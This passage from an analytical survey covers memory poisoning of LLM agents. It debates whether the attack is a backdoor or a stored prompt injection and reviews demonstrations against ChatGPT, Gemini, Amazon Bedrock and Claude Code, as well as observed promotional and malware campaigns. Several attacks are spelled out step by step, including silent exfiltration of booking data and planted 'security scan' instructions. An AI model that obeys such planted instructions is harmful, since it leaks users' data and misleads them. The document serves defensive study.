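Copies are common enough to matter, as MemoryDojo's later sessions showed, and a search for the original wording may miss a reworded copy. Recording what each memory was derived from can help. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes Zep Agent Skills, which links each part of a saved procedure to the sessions that support it. If someone deletes one of those sessions, the system withdraws the procedure from search until somebody repairs it.

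*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses a language model as an auditor that filters retrieved memories before the agent reads them. Filtering out a poisoned entry does not by itself delete it from the store. If the entry stays there, the auditor has to catch it every time it is retrieved. An auditor that catches it 90% of the time has only about a 12% chance of catching it in all of 20 independent retrievals.

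If the defender can't find every copy, they can restore the whole memory from a backup made before the attack. That requires knowing roughly when the attack happened, and it erases everything useful the agent has learned since.

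## Is poisoned memory a backdoor or a stored prompt injection?

The defences tried on agent memory come from research on backdoors and on prompt injection, and researchers in the two fields also disagree about what the attack is. Chen and colleagues present AgentPoison as the first backdoor attack on agents that use retrieval. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues start from indirect prompt injection and treat memory as what makes an injection last.

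### The first indirect prompt injections

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker can put a malicious prompt in a web page, an e-mail or a piece of code and wait for somebody else's application to read it. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker types the prompt directly.

They tested Bing Chat, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and their own chat applications that could search the web, handle e-mail and save notes. Bing Chat followed instructions hidden in a web page's code, usually for the rest of the conversation, including some that would have ended the chat if a user had typed them. One injection told it to persuade the user to reveal a name without raising suspicion, and it generated its own strategy for doing so. In another test, an e-mail containing an injection made an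 assistant send the injection to the user's contacts. These were demonstrations, with no success rates reported, and the attack on Copilot was much less effective in larger programs.

In one demonstration, an application built on GPT-4 read an injection and stored part of it in long-term memory, a simple list of keys and values. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then started talking like a pirate, following the injection's instructions. Greshake and colleagues also warned that an injection could spread through a memory that several applications share.

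The application in this test behaved normally until it received a particular request, much like a model with a backdoor. Greshake and colleagues call indirect prompt injection "conceptually similar" to backdoor attacks on language models, but say it takes less skill and money and almost no control over the model. They also use "backdoor" in the older security sense of a hidden way into a system, to describe a model that keeps fetching new commands from the attacker's server. A network with a *BadNets* backdoor doesn't need to contact the attacker.

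### The argument for calling it a backdoor

The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker plants something in the system before the harm occurs.
2. The system's ordinary behaviour stays normal.
3. A condition sets off the harm.
4. The operator's usual checks miss it.

An obvious objection is that the model's weights have not changed, which is why Gu and colleagues' definition excludes ordinary prompt injection. But an agent's behaviour depends on its memory as well as its weights. It can be written as A(x; Θ, M), where x is the request and everything the agent reads during the session, Θ the weights and M the memory. In an ordinary injection, the malicious text is part of x. Once the agent has stored it, the text is part of M, and the trigger condition becomes:

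for every x with P(x) = 1, A(x; Θ, M′) is the attacker's action and differs from A(x; Θ, M\*)

Here M′ is the poisoned memory and M\* is the memory the agent would have had without the attack. This extends the definition in *BadNets*, which covers only parameters, but keeps the central idea that someone has altered the system's stored state and the alteration shows only on some inputs.

### Five kinds of poisoned memory

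All five kinds in the table satisfy the premise about planting. They differ on the other three.

| Poisoned memory | Ordinary behaviour | What sets off the harm | Would usual checks miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry with an optimised trigger phrase | Mostly normal | The phrase | Yes, unless someone examines the entries |
| Record tied to a victim's term | Mostly normal | A request about the term | Yes, unless a test covers the term |
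| False fact | Normal on other topics | A request on its topic | Yes, if the claim is plausible |
| Instruction loaded in every session | Normal only if few tasks involve it | Any task to which it applies | Less likely the more often it applies |
| Poisoned procedure | Normal in other tasks | A task that seems to match | Yes, if the task still succeeds |

AgentPoison's optimised phrase fits the argument best, but even here the premise about checks is doubtful. Chen and colleagues kept the correct solutions in the driving agent's entries because, they write, poisoned entries with altered solutions are "easily detected by utility examination". They did alter the solutions in the health-records agent's entries, so an operator who checked those solutions could have found the poison. Perhaps few operators would check, but the entries, unlike a network's weights, are in plain language.

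MINJA plants the kind of record that is tied to a victim's term. The attacker chooses the patient but adds nothing to the doctor's question. This resembles the targeted poisoning of spam filters, but MINJA's rule is more general than an attack on one fixed message because it can work on any new question about the patient. MINJA counts as a backdoor if a naturally occurring trigger is enough, as it is in TrojAI's definition.

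An instruction in every session's prompt seems to have no trigger. When Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* examined ChatGPT's memory, every session's prompt included the saved memories, in a section at the end of the system prompt. If the agent also acted on the instruction in every session, P(x) would be 1 for every request. The attacker would have no ordinary behaviour left to preserve, and the first test would reveal the attack.

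A stored instruction can be in the prompt and still have no effect until some condition is met. Yang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to send copies of invoices to an outside address, which does nothing until the user has an invoice to send. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes a similar rule that changes the recipient named in expense summaries. The agent still produces the summary, so it would pass a test that only checks whether it finished the task. In both examples the condition is in the wording of the instruction, whereas AgentPoison puts it in the retrieval step.

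An instruction that applies to many tasks is harder to hide. When Yang and colleagues tuned the malicious texts for the memory system Letta, the agent acted on the poison about three times as often, and the share of all its tasks that passed the success checks fell from 69.5% to 53.7%. This doesn't prove that the poison caused the drop, because task success with another system, Memora, rose when they tuned the texts.

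In *BadNets* the attacker chooses the trigger, P. An attacker who poisons a procedure plants a harmful step but doesn't fully control when it runs, because the agent that turns a finished task into a reusable procedure also decides what the procedure is for. Dash and colleagues point out that an agent will use a broadly described procedure for every task that seems to match, including tasks the attacker never thought of.

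MPBench's conditional commands can also be mistaken for backdoor triggers, but their condition sets off the saving of the poison, not the later harm.

### Is a topic a trigger?

A false fact that comes up whenever its topic does is the hardest of the five to classify. Those who favour the backdoor label can argue that a topic is a trigger. Researchers already accept such triggers in trained models, as with the shopping agent that bought one brand whenever a user asked for sneakers. If that rule is a backdoor in the model's weights, it should also be one in a memory entry.

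But every memory entry that an agent finds by searching has a topic that brings it up. Suppose an agent has an honest but outdated note that the office closes at five, when it now closes at four. The agent behaves normally until somebody asks about the office's hours, then gives a wrong answer, and ordinary tests are unlikely to catch the error. The only reason not to call this note a backdoor is that nobody planted it, which is a fact about its history rather than its behaviour. Relying on history is reasonable up to a point, since it also separates backdoors from adversarial examples. But then a lie that somebody slips into an encyclopedia is also a backdoor, with its subject as the trigger, and the word covers almost all successful misinformation.

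A narrower rule would count an attack as a backdoor only if the only connection between the condition and the harm is the one the attacker made. AgentPoison would qualify, because the two odd words in its trigger have nothing to do with deleting a patient's data. A question about opening hours and a false statement about opening hours share a subject, so that case would not qualify. MINJA's records fall in between, because a question about a patient naturally retrieves records about that patient, but only the attacker's reasoning leads from those records to another patient's prescriptions.

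This rule would exclude the sneaker-buying agent, which was described as backdoored in its original paper, so it doesn't match established usage. The rule is still more useful to a defender. A defender can detect some arbitrary triggers by their strange wording or isolated embeddings, without knowing what they set off. A plausible false fact has no separate trigger to find, so the defender has to check whether it is true or where it came from.

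### How well the injection label fits

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call the attack "cross-session stored prompt injection". They borrow the name from stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker posts malicious code that a website saves and later visitors' browsers run. By their definition, the attacker's influence must survive the session in which it arrived, enter the prompt in a later session, and change what the agent does. All five kinds of poisoned memory can meet this definition because it doesn't require a special trigger or require the agent to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

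Prompt injection usually means hidden instructions, and a false fact contains none. Xie and colleagues ran 486 test cases with five models on an agent that had a memory, files and tools. The agent received the attacker's request in one session and a harmless user's request in the next. Averaged over shopping, travel and finance tasks, attacks meant to plant a false fact succeeded from end to end in 73.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for those meant to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those meant to change a preference. The term "prompt injection" therefore fits the most successful attacks least well, at least once the false fact is stored, although the request that planted it may have contained an instruction.

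Dash and colleagues call memory poisoning "fundamentally different from prompt injection" for two reasons. First, they say the malicious text can look like an ordinary fact, policy or past experience. This is true of three of their six attacks, but the other three use commands or conspicuous repetition. Second, they say an injection must be in the prompt every time, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. Greshake and colleagues' pirate test is a counterexample, since the application read the original injection once and acted on it again after a reset.

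Xie and colleagues offer a better way to relate the terms, by using them to describe different aspects of an attack. "Direct" and "indirect" injection describe how the malicious content arrives, "memory poisoning" names the part of the system it corrupts, and their own term covers the whole course of the attack. "Backdoor" could then describe how the system behaves afterward, so one attack could be both an injection and a backdoor.

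One example is MemPoison, an attack by Hongtao Wang, Se Yang and colleagues (2026) that has the same name as Gao and colleagues' benchmark. The attacker plants what Wang and colleagues call a backdoor, which should stay dormant until a trigger appears. If users share the agent's memory, the attacker can plant the backdoor by talking to the agent. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker can hide the text in a web page, document or e-mail, which is indirect prompt injection. The attacker may also hide the trigger in a document that the user later asks the agent to summarise, so nobody has to type it.

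Many memory systems extract and rewrite what they store, and would drop a meaningless trigger or separate it from the malicious content. Hongtao Wang and colleagues therefore search for a trigger that resembles a name, because language models tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text. They also connect the trigger and the malicious content in one statement so that both are stored in the same entry. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time. The backdoor therefore depends on a trigger that keeps its exact form in storage, and injection is only one way to deliver it.

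### Which ancestry the authors claim

The July 2024 version of *AgentPoison* cites neither *BadNets* nor Greshake and colleagues' paper among its 41 references. Chen and colleagues place their attack after BadChain and other recent work on language models, and say they follow the usual assumptions of backdoor attacks on such models and of poisoning attacks on retrieval systems. Their claim to be first can hold only for agents that use retrieval. They acknowledge earlier backdoor attacks on agents through training data, and *Phantom*, which appeared two months before *AgentPoison*, has the subtitle *General Backdoor Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Language Generation*. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, repeats the claim with that limit.

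Yang and colleagues cite Greshake and colleagues in their first paragraph and do not cite *BadNets*. They mention AgentPoison only as earlier work on optimising malicious texts. They almost certainly knew about the research on backdoors, because two of them, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, also worked on Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models. Severi also co-wrote *Phantom*, which describes a poisoned document as a backdoor, whereas the paper with Yang describes a poisoned memory as the result of an injection.

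*Phantom* and MemoryDojo differ mainly in their threat models. *Phantom*'s attacker designs a document for a chosen trigger word, while MemoryDojo's attacker adds text to one tool result and waits. Papers that emphasise the trigger tend to cite backdoor attacks, and those that emphasise the route into memory tend to cite Greshake and colleagues. A paper's reference list is good evidence of which problem its authors thought they were working on, but it can't show that the other description is wrong.

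### Official classifications

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks on machine learning largely by the stage at which the attacker intervenes. It treats backdoor poisoning as an attack on training, and poisoning a retrieval system's knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. *Phantom* would be an injection under this scheme, although its subtitle uses the word "backdoor".

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used against AI systems, groups its entries by the attacker's goal. It lists poisoning an agent's context, which includes poisoning its memory, under persistence, and has separate entries for prompt injection and training data poisoning. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, also separates memory poisoning from prompt injection. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) lists "Memory and context poisoning" as one risk and the hijacking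 of an agent's goals, including by prompt injection, as another.

None of the three catalogues lists poisoned agent memory under backdoors. That doesn't refute the argument from the four premises, because attacks can be classified by stage, purpose or risk without considering whether the harm is conditional. But an organisation that keeps statistics by these categories could count the same incident as an injection under one catalogue and as memory poisoning under another.

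### What depends on the label

Researchers who think in terms of triggers tend to examine the user's request. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that blocks requests with high perplexity and a defence that rephrases every request. The harmful outcome still occurred in 47.2% of the driving agent's tests with the filter and 50.0% with rephrasing, compared with 54.7% to 59.6% without a defence. The defences also did little for the question-answering agent. Rephrasing did reduce the rate for the health-records agent to 17.0%, from between 53.7% and 68.9%, but this result appears only in the appendix. Neither defence would help against a false fact in memory, because the user's request would contain nothing unusual.

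Defenders who treat poisoned memory as prompt injection examine the incoming text, but their detectors miss most of the plausible falsehoods in MPBench. Dash and colleagues conclude that the defence belongs at the point where the agent writes to memory. Xie and colleagues similarly want developers to control how outside information gains influence over an agent, as well as filter what comes in.

The label also affects how dangerous an attack appears, because the same poisoned entry can have several correct success rates. Suppose an entry works on 80% of requests about its topic and never on others, and 5% of requests are about that topic. A researcher who follows the practice for backdoors tests only requests that contain the trigger and reports 80%. One who counts all later tasks, as MemoryDojo does, reports 0.80 × 0.05, or 4%. The chance that the attack works at least once in 20 independent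 tasks is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. MPBench's "attack success rate" would be a fourth number, because it measures only whether the agent stored the poison.

Finally, the label influences who people expect to fix the fault. If attackers reach the memory by the routes Chen and colleagues assume, the job would probably fall to the company that hosts it, or to whoever chose an unverified source. If the fault is that language models can't reliably tell instructions from data, the model's maker seems responsible. Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that make memory poisoning possible. Two are limits of the model, two are faults in the system prompt, such as vague rules about what to save, and five are in the agent's architecture, such as the lack of any check before an entry is stored. The agent's developer could work on the last seven without waiting for a better model.

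## Demonstrations, incidents and the dispute over realism

Security researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Code, so makers of AI products have already had to say who should fix it. A demonstration shows that an attack can work on a real product, but not that anyone else would carry it out. Evidence of that requires observing attempts by people who aren't researchers. Confirming harm is harder still, because it requires a victim and evidence that the poisoning caused the damage.

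### ChatGPT and Gemini

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT through prompt injection. OpenAI closed his report because it considered this a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration with more obvious consequences, which he describes in his post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In the demonstration, a user of ChatGPT's Mac application opens a malicious web page or document, and ChatGPT saves an instruction from it in memory. In every later conversation, ChatGPT displays an invisible image from the attacker's server. The image's address contains what the user and ChatGPT have written, so the server receives the conversation when the application requests the image.

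Rehberger had reported leaks through images in April 2023, and that December OpenAI added a check that protected only the web version of ChatGPT. Memory made the leak much worse, because one visit to a malicious page now affected all later conversations. OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac application in September 2024, but Embrace The Red points out that a website could still write to ChatGPT's memory. Attackers who find another way to get data out can therefore plant instructions the same way. In Radware's later *ZombieAgent* demonstration, a shared file planted a memory that made ChatGPT leak data before it answered any question.

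Google's Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing an outside document, a defence that ChatGPT apparently lacked. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this by delaying the save. The user asks for a summary of a document, and hidden text in it makes Gemini add to its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user's next message contains a common word such as "yes". The summary ends with a question that the user is likely to answer with "yes". If the user does, Gemini treats the save as the user's request. When Rehberger then asked Gemini his age, it gave the false age from the document. MPBench's conditional commands work in the same way.

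Rehberger reported this to Google in December 2024 and published it in 2025. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low but left open whether the product team would fix the fault. The low rating is partly justified because the user has to open a malicious document and keep talking, and Gemini displays a notice with a link whenever it saves a memory. Embrace The Red objects that the effect on an individual user can still be significant.

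### Amazon Bedrock and Claude Code

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a service that companies use to make their own agents. In October 2025, Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* described a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. At the end of each session, a language model summarised the conversation, and Bedrock put the summary into the agent's system instructions in later sessions. The attack used this step:

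1. The attacker persuades a user to give the assistant the address of a web page about national parks.
2. The page contains hidden text that imitates the format of the summary prompt, so that the model mistakes part of it for the system's own instructions.
3. The assistant answers the user's question normally, because the hidden text has nothing to do with it.
4. When the session ends, the model copies the attacker's instructions into the summary.
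5. Days later the user books a trip, and the assistant sends the booking details to the attacker's server without mentioning it.

Dash and colleagues call this write channel "compaction". In its default summary prompt, Amazon tells the model never to leave out any detail of the conversation, which probably helps the attacker. Developers can set Bedrock to keep memories for up to 365 days.

Unit 42 ran the test with Bedrock's optional Guardrails switched off and doesn't consider the result a flaw in Bedrock itself. Amazon replied that developers can easily prevent such attacks by switching on the Guardrails policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that this would stop the attack it demonstrated, but reports no test with the policy on. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a minimal configuration, but not how well the policy would work against an attacker who expected it.

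In 2026 Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code. The user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude offers to install the project's packages, and the user approves. One package runs a script during installation, which is normal, but this script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changes a setting to add the attacker's text to the prompt before each request. If the user has turned memory off, the script turns it back on whenever Claude starts.

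The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent did so each time. With a different memory, the agent advised the user to store a secret key in a source file shared with other programmers, without warning that this was unsafe.

Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which Cisco says significantly reduces the danger. Anthropic also said that the agent should trust whoever uses the computer, including any script that runs under the user's account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This defence is reasonable on access, because a script that can rewrite memory files can usually steal the key directly. But it doesn't address persistence, because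 a user who deletes the malicious package may go on getting bad advice from an agent that seems to be working normally.

In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher names the attack MemoryTrap. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, credits MemoryTrap in its introduction with showing how one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents. Cisco's own account demonstrates persistence across sessions and projects on one computer, and mentions spread to other team members only as a possibility.

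None of these demonstrations included a success rate, so they can't be compared with the laboratory results. All of them also needed the user to do something, such as open a page or approve an installation. But they show that the attacks work on products with default or ordinary settings, which an experiment on a researcher's own agent can't establish.

### Promotional memories

The best evidence that people outside research want to poison memory comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt combines a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The most aggressive prompts contained a complete sales pitch.

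Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one of them sold security products. They needed little skill, because a free software package and several website plugins generate the buttons. The package's promoters present the technique as a way to get cited more often by language models.

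These figures show that at least 31 companies were trying to influence assistants' memories, but not how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the text, or whether any assistant later changed a recommendation because of it. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

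Microsoft also counted fifty different prompts, not fifty messages, so one prompt could have reached a single person or a million. It doesn't say how many links it examined, so we can't calculate how common the prompts were. It may well have missed many, because it counted links in e-mails and the buttons are mostly on websites. Its conclusion that the technique is "already widespread" is therefore plausible, but the count doesn't establish it.

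A machine-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), inflated the figures by reporting the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies". Microsoft also illustrates the danger with a scenario, clearly labelled as possible, in which a small business fails after its assistant recommends putting its reserves into cryptocurrency. A reader in a hurry could take this for a real case.

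Laboratory results are little help in estimating how many of the attempts worked, because attacks on preferences rarely succeeded in Xie and colleagues' tests but often did in Pulipaka and colleagues'. The attempts also used a different route into memory from the attacks in those tests. A visitor who clicks the button sends the prompt as their own message, so a defence that records where each memory came from might label the resulting memory as the user's.

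### Instructions planted by malware

A more clearly criminal case appeared in May 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Socket found a campaign it called TrapDoor in the public collections where programmers download JavaScript, Python and Rust code. Attackers had published at least 34 malicious packages in more than 384 versions. The packages looked like useful tools for cryptocurrency or AI developers, but they stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys.

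Some of them also planted hidden instructions in the files that the programming assistants Cursor and Claude Code read for guidance on a project. The instructions told the assistant to run a "security scan" that collected secrets and sent them to the attackers. The attackers proposed similar files to several well-known open-source AI projects through the normal process for outside contributions. Socket believes they were testing whether the projects would accept such files.

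The contents of these guidance files persist between sessions and reach the prompt in much the same way as notes an agent writes for itself. Cisco's script on Claude Code relied on the same effect. The files are not memory in the narrow sense, however, because a programmer normally writes them.

The numbers of packages and versions measure how much the attackers published, not how many people they harmed. The Hacker News gives no victims' names or download counts. Even a confirmed theft would not show that the hidden instructions had worked, because the packages also contained ordinary code that searched for secrets without an AI assistant. The attackers seem to have added the instructions as an extra that took little effort, which suggests they found the idea worth trying but weren't willing to depend on it.

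### What it would take to confirm harm

Neither of these reports identifies anyone harmed by a poisoned memory, but such harm would be difficult to prove. If an assistant recommended a cloud provider that turned out to be a bad choice, an investigator would have to find the poisoned entry, trace it to a link or document, and show that the assistant would have recommended something else without it. The user may have deleted the entry or never known it existed. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that no harm has occurred, particularly for attacks that only shift recommendations.

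The evidence on backdoors in model weights is similar. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe hidden triggers as "not currently being seen in the wild", though they did find other attacks on AI systems. Criminals have uploaded models that run malicious code when loaded, and other attackers have tried to shift what Gmail's spam filter counts as spam. Reese and colleagues also cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code. The ByteDance case comes closest to real damage from inside a training process, but details are scarce, and nobody has alleged that the intern planted a trigger.

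### Warnings from companies that sell protection

Most of these warnings come from companies that sell security products, including Cisco, Radware and Socket. Unit 42's article recommends several Palo Alto Networks products, and Microsoft's explains how to find suspicious links with its Defender software. The Cisco researcher who wrote about MemoryTrap for OWASP also co-leads OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, so that entry and Cisco's finding are not fully independent evidence of the same danger.

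Commercial interest doesn't make the demonstrations unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their products in response to them, which they would hardly have done if the attacks hadn't worked. It is a bigger problem for claims about how common attacks are, because outsiders can't check them. For example, only Microsoft can count the links in the e-mail traffic it monitors. AI companies have an interest in playing down attacks, so a vendor that rates an attack on its own product as low risk isn't neutral either.

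### Do researchers study attacks that anyone would use?

The dispute over realism is older than agents with memory. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews with 28 organisations. Most lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, and poisoning was the attack that worried them most. Later papers on poisoning often cited this result to justify their research. But the interviews measured concern, and an organisation can worry about an attack it has never experienced, perhaps because researchers have written so much about it.

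In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that researchers had tested attacks with the same aim under different conditions, some unrealistic, so nobody could say which attacks were most dangerous. When they tested the attacks under the same conditions, the results depended heavily on details of the set-up. Some attacks lost much of their effect when the victim trained the network with standard techniques such as random changes to the training images. They concluded that existing methods might not work in realistic settings, and built a benchmark so that others could compare attacks fairly.

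Some of the same problems have appeared in research on agent memory. Papers define a successful attack differently, from storing an entry to causing a harmful action. MINJA also became much less effective when Sunil and colleagues gave the agent a few correct records.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the threat models of the six most-studied kinds of attack. Each threat model applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had access to information that is seldom available in practice.

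This criticism applies much more to some attacks on retrieval and memory than to others. AgentPoison and BadChain depend on getting a trigger into someone else's request, whereas Rehberger's attacker needs only a web page or document that the victim will open. The attempts that Microsoft and Socket observed also used plain-language instructions, with no optimised trigger. So far, the observed attackers have chosen the methods that require the least access and knowledge, as the critics would expect.

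The critics' case is weaker if they mean that nobody has a motive. The companies in Microsoft's report tried to use memory to get much the same result that the experiments got by training models to favour one brand or company.

### TrojAI's seven years

The US government started a large research programme on backdoors before there was any sign of criminals using them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and began it in 2020. The programme was meant to find ways to detect backdoors in finished models, since government agencies often use models trained by others. IARPA held a series of challenge rounds with a public leaderboard. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST and other testers ran them on collections of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen.

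As the field changed, the rounds moved from image classifiers in 2020 to text classifiers in 2021, then to object detection, malware analysis and reinforcement learning, and finally to large language models in 2024. In 2022 the programme added backdoor removal to its aims, because discarding an expensive model every time a detector flagged one would be impractical.

In their final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detection. Some detectors look for statistical anomalies in the weights. They are fast and work best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. Others search for the trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does. This takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models got larger. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do much new work for each type of model.

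According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor without damaging the model's ordinary performance remains an unsolved problem. They call large language models a "security crisis" and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models. Their claim about detection may be too sweeping, because Microsoft's scanner, also published in 2026, found most of the backdoored language models in its tests. But those models had fixed triggers, and Reese and colleagues are also concerned about triggers that consist of abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

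TrojAI also provides some evidence on whether anyone uses backdoors. The researchers ran its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. But the methods become less reliable on large models, so the researchers could have missed a well-hidden backdoor.

A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. TrojAI found that models often develop "natural" trojans when they learn misleading shortcuts from clean data. An attacker can exploit some of these as if they were planted triggers. A detector can reveal such a weakness in a public model, but not whether anyone planted it. Scanning alone is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute over realism.

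### Research before the attacks

Reese and colleagues accept that most known cases of poisoned models are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. But they argue that attackers will have more reason to use backdoors as AI spreads through infrastructure and public services, and that defenders should understand the weaknesses before that happens. Reese managed TrojAI and many of his co-authors worked on it, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as important. Their argument has merit regardless, because a defence like TrojAI's takes years to develop, and work that began only after the first serious attack would come too late for the early victims.

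The order of events gives some support for this. Rehberger reported to OpenAI in May 2024 that a web page could write to ChatGPT's memory, and Microsoft described companies trying to plant memories 21 months later. A January 2026 report by Reese and colleagues describes the "Rules File Backdoor", a published attack that hides instructions in the guidance files of programming assistants. Socket found criminals planting instructions in such files in May 2026.

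The order doesn't prove that the attackers learned from the researchers. Companies have manipulated search engines for decades and could easily have thought to do the same to AI assistants. Researchers also publish so many attacks that almost anything criminals try will resemble an earlier paper. Most published attacks may never be used. Nine years after *BadNets*, Reese and colleagues still knew of no hidden trigger in the wild.

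Publication can help attackers as well as defenders, but it led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix parts of their products before either had reported a criminal attack using these methods. The reply is more convincing for attacks like these, which need little access and are easy to copy, than for attacks that require control over a model's training. Once somebody has packaged an attack as a website plugin, people can use it without understanding the research or even thinking of themselves as attackers.
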